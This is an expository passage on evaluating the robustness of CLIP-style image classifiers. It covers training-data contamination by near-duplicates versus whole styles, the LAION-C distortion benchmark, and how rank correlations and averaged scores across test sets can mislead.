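Near duplicates are too rare to explain CLIP's results. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with near duplicates in LAION, compared with 35% of the sketches least similar to anything in it. Only 3.1% of the sketches had near duplicates, so if the model had scored 35% on those too, its overall score would have fallen by only about one point (0.031 × 34).

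Images that are merely very similar to the test images could still matter. To remove them, the team measured how close each test image *t* comes to its nearest neighbour in a training set *D*:

$$s(t, D) = \max_{x \in D} \cos(v_t, v_x).$$

They calculated this for ImageNet's training set and then deleted every LAION image that was closer to *t* than ImageNet's nearest image. In an invented example, the ImageNet image nearest to the lighthouse drawing has a similarity of 0.60. LAION contains a copy of the drawing (0.98), another drawing of a lighthouse (0.75) and a drawing of a windmill (0.55). The procedure deletes both lighthouse drawings and keeps the windmill.

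Before this step, the team had removed duplicates within LAION, leaving about 200 million images (LAION-200M), and had added ImageNet's training photographs. They then trained a new CLIP ViT-B/32 on each reduced version.

| Images removed | Number removed (millions) | ImageNet validation (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| those close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
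| those close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| those close to any of the six test sets | 12.4 | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Removing training images similar to those in ImageNet-Sketch lowered the model's accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points. It still scored 44.8%, while a classifier trained on ImageNet with the same clean accuracy would be expected to score about 14%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that very similar images are one factor in CLIP's performance but not the main one, and attributed most of the rest to the size and diversity of the training data.

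The procedure equalises the distance to the nearest training image but not the number of fairly similar ones. After the removal, LAION still had 8.9 million images whose similarity to a test sketch was more than 90% of the permitted maximum, while ImageNet had 131,000. Many drawings of other objects also remained, like the windmill in the example. The team knew this and didn't claim to have measured performance on an unfamiliar style. They thought removing every sketch would require a nearly perfect classifier and a decision about whether things like tattoos and small drawings on photographed objects count as sketches.

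They also did the reverse, keeping only the 100 million images most similar to the six test sets. A CLIP model trained on these averaged 50.7% across the six, the same as one trained on all 200 million. A model trained on 100 million images selected without reference to the tests averaged 43.7%. Selecting training images for their similarity to a benchmark can therefore raise the score substantially, so an evaluator should find out how the developer filtered the data as well as whether it still contains copies of the test images.

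### Building a training set without renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried the harder task of removing a whole style (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, ICLR 2025). One of the team labelled 19,000 images from LAION-200M as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, using the same texture rule as for the test sets, at a rate of 750 to 1,000 images an hour. Two colleagues relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority label matched the original 93% of the time.

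The team used 13,000 of the labelled images to train classifiers that sort images by style, and kept the rest for checking them. Two properties of such a classifier matter here:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{photographs accepted}}{\text{all images accepted}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{photographs accepted}}{\text{all photographs}}.$$

A stricter threshold results in fewer accepted images but also fewer mistakes. The team wanted a clean training set more than a complete one, so they set the threshold for 98% precision. At that setting, the best classifier for photographs found only 41% of the photographs, and the best classifier for renditions found 35% of the renditions. Any image that neither classifier accepted counted as ambiguous.

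| Training set | Confident photographs (%) | Confident renditions (%) | Ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 36.0 | 0.4 | 63.6 |
| LAION-200M | 28.4 | 7.9 | 63.7 |
| LAION-200M, without images close to the six test sets | 29.6 | 6.4 | 64.0 |

LAION-200M therefore contains at least 7.9% renditions, about 16 million images. The true share is probably much higher, since roughly a quarter of the 19,000 hand-labelled images were renditions. If the classifier finds 35% of renditions, a count of 7.9% also implies a total of about 22%.

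The last row helps to explain the 2023 result. After the team deleted 12.4 million images for being too similar to the test images, the training data still contained at least 11 million clear renditions, so the CLIP model that did so well on sketches had trained on many drawings.

### Training without renditions

The images confidently classified as photographs became a training set called LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and those confidently classified as renditions became LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The team trained CLIP models on LAION-Natural, on a random sample of LAION-200M the same size as LAION-Natural, and on versions of LAION-Natural in which renditions replaced some of the photographs. They tested all the models on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

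| Training images (57 million in each case) | Average on five photographic sets (%) | Average on seven rendition sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million renditions swapped in | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million renditions swapped in | 38.6 | 42.1 |

When trained without renditions, CLIP was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample, and slightly more accurate on photographs. The swaps are the strongest evidence, because the number of images and the training method stayed the same. Replacing less than a quarter of the photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by 0.7 points.

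Effective robustness followed a similar pattern. The models trained on LAION-Natural were as robust as those trained on ordinary LAION data on shifted photographs such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but on renditions their robustness was much closer to that of conventional ImageNet classifiers. Fang and colleagues had traced CLIP's robustness to its training images without identifying which ones mattered. Robustness to renditions seems to come largely from other renditions in the training data.

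Some renditions probably remained in LAION-Natural. At 98% precision, about a million of its 57 million images would not be clear photographs, and precision was only 95% on a separate set of labelled images. Any remaining renditions would have helped the photographs-only model, so its score might have been lower without them.

Removing close neighbours of the test images from CLIP's training data lowered its score on sketches by a few points, while removing nearly all renditions more than halved its accuracy on renditions. For these test sets, training on images in the same style as the test (domain contamination) therefore seems to matter much more than training on near-copies of the test images (sample contamination). Researchers can learn little about whether a test is new to a model by searching only for duplicates.

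### The best mixture

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also looked for the best proportion of renditions in the training set. They kept the set's size fixed, varied the proportion, and plotted each model's accuracy on photographs against its accuracy on renditions. The best proportion was the one whose point lay furthest from the origin.

The paper gives inconsistent ranges for the best ratio of renditions to photographs. The main text gives 1:3 to 1:1, while the caption of the corresponding figure gives 1:1 to 3:1. Only 1:1 falls in both ranges. The criterion also weights both kinds of image equally, so a developer who expects mostly photographs would want fewer renditions than it implies.

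In a second experiment, the team added increasing numbers of renditions to a fixed set of training photographs. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Training on photographs evidently helps a model recognise renditions, but adding a small number of renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of photographs. Adding renditions also slightly improved accuracy on photographs, though the benefit soon levelled off.

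### Limits of the retraining experiments

All the CLIP models in the study used the ViT-B/32 architecture and were trained on at most 57 million images. OpenAI's CLIP was trained on 400 million, and some later encoders on billions. On most rendition sets, the models trained only on photographs had about 0.4 times the accuracy of models trained on equally large random samples. This ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, which is some reason to expect it to hold for larger training sets, but checking this would require a far larger collection of filtered photographs.

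Architecture is less of a concern. Kempf and colleagues controlled the styles in much smaller training sets and got consistent results with two other image networks, two other base datasets and SigLIP's training objective.

Their results complicate the interpretation, however, because about two fifths of the gain in sketch accuracy from training on every style instead of photographs alone came from paintings, clip art and other non-sketch styles. LAION-Natural lacks these styles as well as sketches, so a model trained on it also loses variety that might have helped it recognise sketches without having seen any. CLIP seems partly able to generalise to sketches after training on paintings, but that is a separate question from whether it can do so after training on photographs alone.

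The LAION experiments also didn't control which objects appeared in each style. If LAION's renditions show more animals than its photographs do, for example, some of the difference could be due to the objects. The team didn't test ambiguous images separately either. A photograph of a tattooed arm contains a drawing, and many such images might be enough to teach a model about drawings.

### Making a model forget a style

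Retraining takes a lot of computation, about 8,000 hours on A100 graphics processors for the 28 or so CLIP models in the LAION study. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make an existing CLIP ViT-B/32 forget the styles in DomainNet. They continued training it on 595,000 ordinary captioned images to preserve its general abilities. At the same time, they trained it to give DomainNet images vectors that a second network could not distinguish from those of random noise.

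| Test set | Original CLIP (%) | Continued training only (%) | Continued training and forgetting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| DomainNet doodles | 12.1 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5 | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| ImageNet validation set | 54.2 | 52.0 | 48.8 |

Forgetting lowered accuracy on DomainNet's sketches by nearly 12 points but on ImageNet-Sketch by less than one. If the model had forgotten how to handle sketches, both scores should have fallen substantially. It seems to have lost some of its ability to recognise DomainNet's images specifically, including its photographs. Son and colleagues present the method only as an approximation, and it doesn't look like a good substitute for a model that never trained on sketches.

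### Checking a training set

When the training data are public, an evaluator can check for both kinds of contamination without retraining a model. For sample contamination, the evaluator encodes the test and training images, finds the training image closest to each test image, inspects the closest pairs by eye, and recalculates the score without the duplicated test images. The choice of encoder affects the result, but probably not much. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated their similarity measurements for ImageNet's training set with a larger encoder, the new values correlated with the original ones at 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the test set.

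Labeling a random sample of the training images is enough to measure domain contamination. At the LAION annotator's speed, labeling 1,000 images takes little more than an hour. If 80 of them are renditions, the estimated share in the whole training set is 8%, give or take 1.7 percentage points.

If a random sample of 1,000 images contains no renditions, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 1.2 million renditions in a set of 400 million images. ImageNet contains a few renditions, but they seem to have little effect on performance. When the LAION team trained ResNet-50s on about a million ImageNet images that their classifier had identified as photographs, the models performed about the same as models trained on equally large random samples of ImageNet.

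If the training data are private, evaluators cannot run any of these checks. They need images that could not have been in the training set, such as new drawings that nobody has put online, or kinds of images that are rare on the web.

### LAION-C

Li and colleagues designed LAION-C (2025) as a replacement for ImageNet-C, with six distortions that they considered too artificial to be common even in web-scale data. They sorted 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs into 16 broad classes, such as "dog", "boat" and "tool", with 273 in each. They then applied every distortion at five strengths, producing 131,040 images.

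The team tested 58 vision models and 19 people. Each person saw 600 images covering two of the six distortions. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each image and two seconds to choose one of 16 icons, so chance accuracy is 6.25%. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five distortion strengths.

| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Best model (%) | Best person (%) | Average person (%) |
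|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | slides regions sideways and separates the colours | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical lines | redraws the image as short coloured line segments | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Luminance checkerboard | lightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | covers the image with circles, stars and squares | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
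| Stickers | covers it with small patches of other photographs | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

The best models roughly matched the best people on the first three distortions and clearly beat them on the others. The best single model, a large network called EVA trained partly on ImageNet labels, averaged 67.5%. The paper's figure of 55.2% for the "best human observer" is the average of the best human results on each distortion. Those results must come from at least three people, so no participant achieved that score.

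Small differences in the table mean little. Each person saw 300 images per distortion, so an individual score near 50% has a margin of error of almost six points. Because of the time limit, the experiment also compared models with people's quick impressions. But neither the margin of error nor the time limit can explain gaps of 35 to 40 points on the checkerboard and geometric shapes.

The models and people also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong (*p*ₒ) with how often that would happen by chance (*p*ₑ):

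$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A value of 1 means both fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. Between models and people, the values ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45. One reason they fail on different images may be that models use the background. At the strongest setting, stickers cover about 92% of the object, yet some models still name it correctly, apparently from the bits of background they can see. So a model that beats people on this distortion isn't necessarily better at recognising partly hidden objects.

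The study also included two generative models from 2024, GPT-4o (August version) and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On a sample of 48,000 images, they averaged 54.1% and 50.2%, above the average person's 47.0%. These models are more than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

### Whether the distortions are really new

LAION-C tests models on unfamiliar images only if its distortions are rare in their training data. Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence. One is a search of LAION for images with ImageNet-C's corruptions, which they found easily. This shows that ImageNet-C is not new to models trained on LAION, but it doesn't show that LAION-C is. The team based its "glitched" distortion on a publicly available program for glitching pictures, so milder versions of that effect are probably online already.

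The LAION-C paper also reports that models score much lower on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. This is only indirect evidence that the images are new to the models, since an image can also be hard because the distortion has destroyed most of it. The team also adjusted the distortions until either people or a ViT-B scored at chance at the highest strength, so the low scores are partly a result of the test's design.

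Another experiment helps separate the two explanations. The team trained a large vision transformer on about 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics, from 51% to 94% on vertical lines and from 70% to 97% on glitched images. Most of the information needed was therefore still in the images, and the model had not already learned to use it. This is better evidence of novelty than the low scores alone. The gains for geometric shapes and stickers are uncertain because two tables in the paper give different starting scores: 64% and about 12% for shapes, and 25% and about 45% for stickers.

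The third kind of evidence is a distance between whole datasets, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An encoder turns each image into a vector, and the FID compares the two sets' average vectors μ and covariance matrices Σ:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

The FID from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. However, the encoder was a CLIP model, the same general type as many of the models under test, so these distances depend on how that type of model represents images. The FID also summarises each dataset as a whole and can miss a small group of images within it. If 1% of LAION-400M contained similar distortions, the average would hardly change, even though the model would have four million such images in its training data.

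Automatic measures of novelty can also fail to predict accuracy. Son and colleagues scored 33 datasets by how unusual their images were compared with ImageNet. The score had almost no correlation (−0.10) with CLIP's accuracy on those datasets after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Combining it with a measure of how unfamiliar the class names were strengthened the correlation to −0.76.

A model's training method can also make a distortion familiar. EVA learned partly by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures, which is good preparation for images covered in shapes or stickers. LAION-C suggests this as a possible reason for EVA's success. It can't be the whole explanation, because BEiT v2 also learned to fill in hidden patches, yet it scored 43.8% on stickers and only 11.8% on geometric shapes.

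A more direct check would be to train a classifier to find distorted images and count how many LAION contains, as the LAION-Natural team did for renditions. Until then, it seems reasonable to treat LAION-C as much less familiar to models than ImageNet-C, without assuming that it is entirely new. It may also become more familiar over time, because its images are public and could end up in future training sets. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on them except for analysis.

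Familiar corruptions can still cause errors, and even mild glass blur lowered the scores of the recent generative models that Saxena and colleagues tested. ImageNet-C remains useful for measuring how well a model handles damaged photographs, even if it no longer shows how the model would handle something new.

### Whether a user needs to care

Someone choosing between two existing models to recognise sketches can reasonably ignore whether a model succeeds because it trained on millions of them, as long as the images to be classified resemble those in the test.

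A model's average score on ImageNet-Sketch doesn't establish how well it will do on the user's own sketches. CLIP's accuracy on the benchmark ranged from 35% for the drawings least like anything in LAION to 69% for those with copies there. Some of that difference may be because conventional drawings of common objects are both easier to recognize and more common online. Even so, a company's unpublished technical drawings are probably more like the unfamiliar group, in which case the average score would overstate the model's accuracy on them.

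Rare objects are another difficulty. Udandarao (2024), in *Pre-Training Concept Frequency Is Predictive of CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, reports that accuracy on a concept rises linearly as its frequency in the training data rises exponentially. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 would therefore help about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. A model can do well on sketches of dogs but fail on sketches of an uncommon machine part, and a benchmark made mostly of common objects would not reveal this.

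The reply also relies on the style staying the same. The original CLIP ViT-B/32 in the forgetting experiment scored 57.9% on DomainNet's sketches and 12.1% on its doodles, although both are simple drawings of the same 345 classes. If success depends on having trained on a style, a good score on sketches is weak evidence that the model will handle the next style users submit.

Users can resolve much of this uncertainty by testing the model on a few hundred of their own images that have never been online. With 400 images, the margin of error is at most about five percentage points, which is small compared with the differences in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar drawings.

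## Ranking models across several benchmarks

The most robust model on one test set may not be the most robust on another. A ranking on sketches helps in choosing a model for photographs that contain misleading words only if models that do well on one also tend to do well on the other. Models mostly rank in the same order on related test sets but often rank differently on unrelated ones, and an average over all the test sets hides these differences.

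### Methods that helped on only some test sets

In the 2021 version of the paper that introduced ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues compared four ways of changing a classifier: making it larger, adding self-attention (layers that let distant parts of an image influence each other), training on altered images, and pretraining on more data. Their summary table marks a change with a plus if the evidence suggested that it helped, and with a minus if there was no such evidence or the evidence suggested the opposite.

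| Change | ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| larger model | + | + | + | − |
| self-attention | + | + | − | − |
| varied data augmentation | + | + | + | − |
| pretraining | + | + | − | − |

DeepFashion Remixed is a set of clothing photographs that vary in viewpoint, zoom, garment size and how much of the garment is hidden. None of the four methods helped on this set, so none helped on every benchmark. All four helped on ImageNet-C and Real Blurry Images, but both sets contain degraded photographs, so success on both is closer to one piece of evidence than two.

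The signs don't show which images a model was pretrained on. On ImageNet-R, the minus for pretraining refers to pretraining on more labelled photographs, but pretraining on Instagram images more than halved the error. Readers therefore can't use the "pretraining" row to predict the effect of pretraining on a different collection of images.

These were all conventional classifiers, but the pattern seems similar for CLIP. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* compares several ways of fine-tuning CLIP and reports that none consistently improved calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), detection of objects from unknown classes, and robustness to changes such as pose. Filtering the training data improved most of the properties tested but not calibration.

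### Strengths and weaknesses on ordinary photographs

Models can have different strengths even within ImageNet's own photographs. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) tested 83 CLIP models, 32 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 127 other ImageNet classifiers. The study used ImageNet-X, which labels the validation photographs for factors such as an unusual pose or an object smaller than usual. For each of ten factors, it plotted accuracy on the photographs with that label against accuracy on the whole set, and looked for groups of models above or below the general trend.

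| Compared with other classifiers of similar overall accuracy | Factors |
|---|---|
| CLIP did better | subcategory, smaller, colour, shape, texture, larger |
| CLIP did worse | pose, partial view |
| CLIP was about the same | background |

The tenth factor, pattern, wasn't among CLIP's strengths, and CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet did better on it than those that were not.

CLIP does better on six of the ten factors, but that doesn't mean it is more robust in general. If two models have the same overall accuracy and one does better on photographs of unusually small objects, it must do worse on the remaining photographs. The method can therefore show which kinds of photographs a model gets wrong, but not whether it makes fewer errors than another model.

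Which factors CLIP models handled well also depended on their training data. At the same overall accuracy, models trained on LAION's public web images were more robust to unusual shapes than models trained on OpenAI's private data, but less robust to unusual poses and backgrounds. Tu and colleagues found no data source better on every factor.

The same kind of trade-off appears between whole test sets. OpenAI and the OpenCLIP project each trained a ViT-L-14 encoder, and the two have almost the same ImageNet accuracy. The SCAM scores below are from Westerhoff and colleagues, and the others are from OpenCLIP's published results. The margins of error treat the two models' results as independent, so a paired test would probably give smaller margins.

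| Test set | OpenAI's data (%) | LAION-2B (%) | Difference (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5 | 75.3 | +0.3 | 0.5 |
| ImageNetV2 | 69.8 | 67.8 | +2.0 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 87.8 | 87.4 | +0.4 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6 | 63.3 | −3.7 | 0.6 |
| ObjectNet | 68.9 | 65.3 | +3.6 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8 | 53.9 | +16.9 | 1.5 |
| SCAM, handwritten word | 40.1 | 62.5 | −22.4 | 4.0 |

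OpenAI's encoder is clearly better on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, and the LAION encoder is clearly better on sketches and misleading words, so neither is more robust in general. The two also differ in how long they trained, so the training images may not account for every difference in the table.

Fine-tuning can produce a similar reversal. Tu and colleagues compared seven pairs of CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet at two image sizes. The models fine-tuned on larger images were more accurate on ImageNet but less accurate on Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the textures in ImageNet photographs with those of artworks. For a LAION ViT-H/14, the larger image size raised ImageNet accuracy from 88% to 89% and lowered Stylized-ImageNet accuracy from 32% to 28%.

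### Measuring agreement with Kendall's rank correlation

A common measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's rank correlation, τ. It goes through every pair of models and checks whether both test sets put the same one ahead. With *n* models, *C* pairs in the same order and *D* pairs in opposite orders, and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values near 0.

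Westerhoff and colleagues report SCAM scores for six encoders of different sizes, all trained on LAION-2B. The next table adds these encoders' scores from OpenCLIP's published results.

| Encoder | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | SCAM (%) | Rank on the first three | Rank on SCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-bigG-14 | 80.1 | 92.1 | 68.9 | 70.9 | 1 | 2 |
| ViT-g-14 | 78.5 | 90.2 | 67.5 | 61.9 | 2 | 6 |
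| ViT-H-14 | 78.0 | 89.3 | 66.6 | 63.0 | 3 | 4 |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.3 | 87.4 | 63.3 | 62.5 | 4 | 5 |
| ViT-B-16 | 70.2 | 80.6 | 56.1 | 69.2 | 5 | 3 |
| ViT-B-32 | 66.6 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 74.7 | 6 | 1 |

The figures for ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14 on ImageNet and the two rendition sets agree with those in LAION's *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP*.

ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch rank the six encoders identically, so τ is 1 for each pair of these sets. To compare ImageNet with SCAM, take the encoders in ImageNet order and read off their SCAM ranks: 2, 6, 4, 5, 3, 1. A pair agrees if the earlier number is smaller. The 2 comes before four larger numbers (6, 4, 5 and 3), and the 4 comes before one (5), which makes five agreements. The other ten of the 15 pairs disagree, so

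$$\tau = \frac{5 - 10}{15} = -0.33.$$

The weakest of the six on ImageNet is the best at resisting handwritten words.

The perfect agreement among the first three test sets is weak evidence that they measure robustness, because test sets can also agree perfectly when they all reflect general accuracy. Larger encoders tend to be better at everything, and accuracy on shifted images usually follows accuracy on clean ones. On the logit scale, each encoder's accuracy on sketches is between 0.54 and 0.61 below its accuracy on photographs. The encoders therefore lie close to a single line, and their order on sketches adds almost no information to their order on ImageNet.

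### How little six models can show

If the order on SCAM were random, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.33 would occur 47% of the time, so the result is no evidence that encoders with better ImageNet accuracy are generally easier to mislead. With six models, a correlation is significant at the usual 5% level only if the two rankings agree on at least 14 of the 15 pairs of models, or disagree on at least 14.

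τ is also unstable. ViT-H-14, ViT-L-14 and ViT-g-14 are within about one point of each other on SCAM, which has only 1,162 images, so their order could easily be due to chance. Depending on their true order, τ could range from −0.47 to −0.07, even if the other models are ranked correctly. Leaving out ViT-B-32 changes τ to 0.

The choice of training run also affects τ. Westerhoff and colleagues tested another ViT-g-14 that was trained on the same collection but processed 12 billion images instead of 34 billion. It scored 69.3% on SCAM, seven points more than the version in the table, although its ImageNet accuracy was nearly two points lower. Replacing the table's version with this one changes τ from −0.33 to −0.07.

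Variation between training runs seems to be small, at least on ImageNet. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, 2023) reports training a ViT-B/32 twice with identical settings and getting ImageNet accuracies about 0.1 points apart. Nobody seems to have published the same check for SCAM, so it isn't clear how much of the seven-point difference would recur if someone repeated both runs.

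Copies of test images in the training data are unlikely to have changed the models' ranking on renditions. Cherti reports results after removing test images with apparent copies in LAION-400M, a smaller dataset built the same way as LAION-2B. The removal changed ViT-H-14's accuracy from 89.32% to 89.21% on ImageNet-R and from 66.57% to 66.59% on ImageNet-Sketch.

Other typographic test sets help check whether the SCAM result holds only for its photographs. The same six encoders also have scores on SCAM's typed version and on two older photographic sets, PAINT and RTA-100.

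| Typographic test set | τ with ImageNet | τ with SCAM |
|---|---|---|
| SCAM (handwritten word) | −0.33 | 1 |
| SynthSCAM (typed word) | −0.33 | 0.73 |
| PAINT | −0.60 | 0.47 |
| RTA-100 | −0.60 | 0.73 |

The typographic sets agree fairly well with each other, and all tend to reverse the ImageNet order. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from SCAM's particular objects and words. But all four rows cover the same six models, so they are weaker evidence than results from twenty-four different models would be, because any peculiarity of these encoders affects every row.

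Adding models to a comparison helps only if they differ in the right way. Westerhoff and colleagues also compared ten ViT-B-16 encoders trained on different collections. Seven processed a billion images during training, and the other three processed between 13 and 34 billion.

| Encoders compared | τ between ImageNet and ImageNet-R | τ between ImageNet and SCAM |
|---|---|---|
| six sizes, all trained on LAION-2B | 1.00 | −0.33 |
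| ten ViT-B-16 encoders with different training data | 0.91 | −0.56 |
| the seven that saw a billion images | 0.81 | −0.14 |

A correlation as strong as −0.56 among ten models would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, but little of it remains among the seven encoders with equal amounts of training. Most likely, longer training made the encoders both more accurate and easier to mislead. Among encoders with similar amounts of training, ImageNet accuracy is therefore probably almost useless for predicting typographic robustness.

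### An audit of 22 models

Developers sometimes harden an encoder against adversarial pixel changes. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also makes the encoder safer in general. The tests covered 22 vision-language models, including three of OpenAI's CLIP models, six hardened CLIP models and four versions of SigLIP 2.

For classification, they used ImageNet-A, RTA-100's photographs of typographic attacks, ImageNet photographs with wrong class names digitally added, and generated pictures of animals. They made the last set by searching for descriptions, such as a dog stretching in fog, that led an image generator to produce pictures a classifier would misclassify.

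The hardened encoders scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, both lower than ordinary CLIP. SigLIP 2 did best in nearly all the tests. Ordinary CLIP did particularly badly on the generated animals, scoring 38.3% even though there were only ten classes to choose from.

The result for hardened encoders fits earlier evidence that adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers did worse than ordinary ones on renditions and blurred photographs. Hardening teaches a model to ignore tiny changes to pixels, and there is no obvious reason that should help it ignore a readable word or find a small object in a cluttered scene.

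Jia and colleagues also looked for the causes of these failures inside CLIP by switching off one attention head at a time. A few heads had a large effect on accuracy on typographic images, but there was no consistent pattern on ImageNet-A or the generated animals. If misleading words and difficult scenes cause errors in different parts of the network, a change that fixes one kind of error may well not fix the other.

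The audit has several limits:

- **Clean accuracy.** The paper describes the hardened models' ImageNet accuracy as comparable to CLIP's, but later says that hardening often lowered performance on standard benchmarks. Some of the loss on ImageNet-A could therefore reflect lower general accuracy, and the audit doesn't report effective robustness.
- **Training data.** As with SigLIP's lead on SCAM, SigLIP 2's could come from its training images, its training method or both.
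- **Added components.** The team also tested the encoders on answering questions and on marking the outline of an object. These tasks needed extra components, which differed between model families, so the scores don't depend on the encoder alone.
- **Generated images.** The search for difficult animal pictures used a CLIP model to check that each picture still matched its class. This could affect which models find the pictures hard.

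The ranking of models also varied by task. BLIP-2, which combines an image encoder with a language model, was hardly affected by misleading text when marking outlines. But its outlines were poor even without misleading text, so this stability had little practical value.

### Test sets built from one model's errors

A test set made from one model's mistakes is unfair to that model and to others like it. Suppose models A, B and C each classify 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and someone builds a hard test set from the 200 that A got wrong. A scores zero on it. If B got 100 of those photographs right, it scores 50%. If C made nearly the same mistakes as A and got only 20 right, it scores 10%. All three models are equally accurate on the original photographs, so the 40-point gap between B and C reflects only how much their mistakes overlap with A's.

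ImageNet-A consists of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, which puts similar models such as the ResNet-101 at a disadvantage. The set is still useful for comparing two models that are about equally different from a ResNet-50. This selection doesn't obviously explain the 17-point gap between the two ViT-L-14 encoders, since they share an architecture and were both trained on captioned images.

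Image size has an unusually large effect on ImageNet-A. OpenAI's ViT-L-14 comes in two versions, one for images 224 pixels wide and one for images 336 pixels wide. According to OpenCLIP's results, the larger input raises accuracy by 1.0 point on ImageNet and by 6.7 points on ImageNet-A. An evaluator who compares encoders at different resolutions could therefore mistake the effect of image size for a difference in training.

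CounterAnimal, a 2024 dataset, has the opposite bias. It sorts animal photographs by background, such as polar bears on snow and polar bears on grass. The difficult backgrounds were chosen using a CLIP model's errors. CLIP models lose a lot of accuracy between the easy and difficult groups, and conventional ImageNet classifiers lose less. But the conventional classifiers had the advantage that B has over C in the example, because their own errors played no part in choosing the difficult backgrounds.

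A second problem is that photographs with different backgrounds can differ in other ways. For example, an animal on an unusual background might also be further away or partly hidden. COVAR, a 2025 study, attributes much of the drop in accuracy on CounterAnimal to causes other than the background. So CounterAnimal is good for finding photographs that CLIP gets wrong, but the size of the drop is a poor estimate of how much CLIP relies on backgrounds.

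ImageNet-A favours CLIP and CounterAnimal favours a conventional classifier, partly because their makers selected images using different models' errors. Neither set is therefore enough to establish which model is more robust. A fairer procedure would select difficult images using several unrelated models, or a rule that doesn't depend on any model's answers.

### What an average hides

Papers often average a model's accuracy over several test sets. If test set *j* has weight *wⱼ*, the difference between models A and B is

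$$\bar a - \bar b = \sum_j w_j\,(a_j - b_j).$$

When test sets are weighted equally, those on which the models differ most have the most influence on the ranking. Across the five ImageNet variants in the comparison of ViT-L-14 encoders, the OpenAI encoder averages 71.4% and the LAION encoder 67.5%. Nearly nine tenths of that lead comes from ImageNet-A. Without ImageNet-A, the averages are nearly equal, at 71.5% and 70.9%. If the evaluator keeps ImageNet-A and adds SCAM, the LAION encoder leads, with 66.7% to 66.2%.

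Averaging scores also gives more weight to an ability that several test sets measure. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch both test renditions and share some drawings, so averaging them with SCAM gives renditions two thirds of the weight. This can decide which of two encoders ranks higher.

| LAION-2B encoder | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | SCAM (%) | Average of all three (%) | Average of renditions and SCAM (%) |
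|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 80.6 | 56.1 | 69.2 | **68.6** | 68.8 |
| ViT-B-32 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 74.7 | 68.3 | **69.9** |

The last column averages the two rendition sets and gives that average the same weight as SCAM. ViT-B-32 scores higher on this measure, while ViT-B-16 scores higher on the simple average. The differences are small, but published rankings often depend on differences of this size.

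One response is to put all the test sets on a common scale. If *mⱼ* is the average score of the models on test set *j* and *sⱼ* is the standard deviation of their scores, the standardised score is

$$z_j = \frac{a_j - m_j}{s_j}.$$

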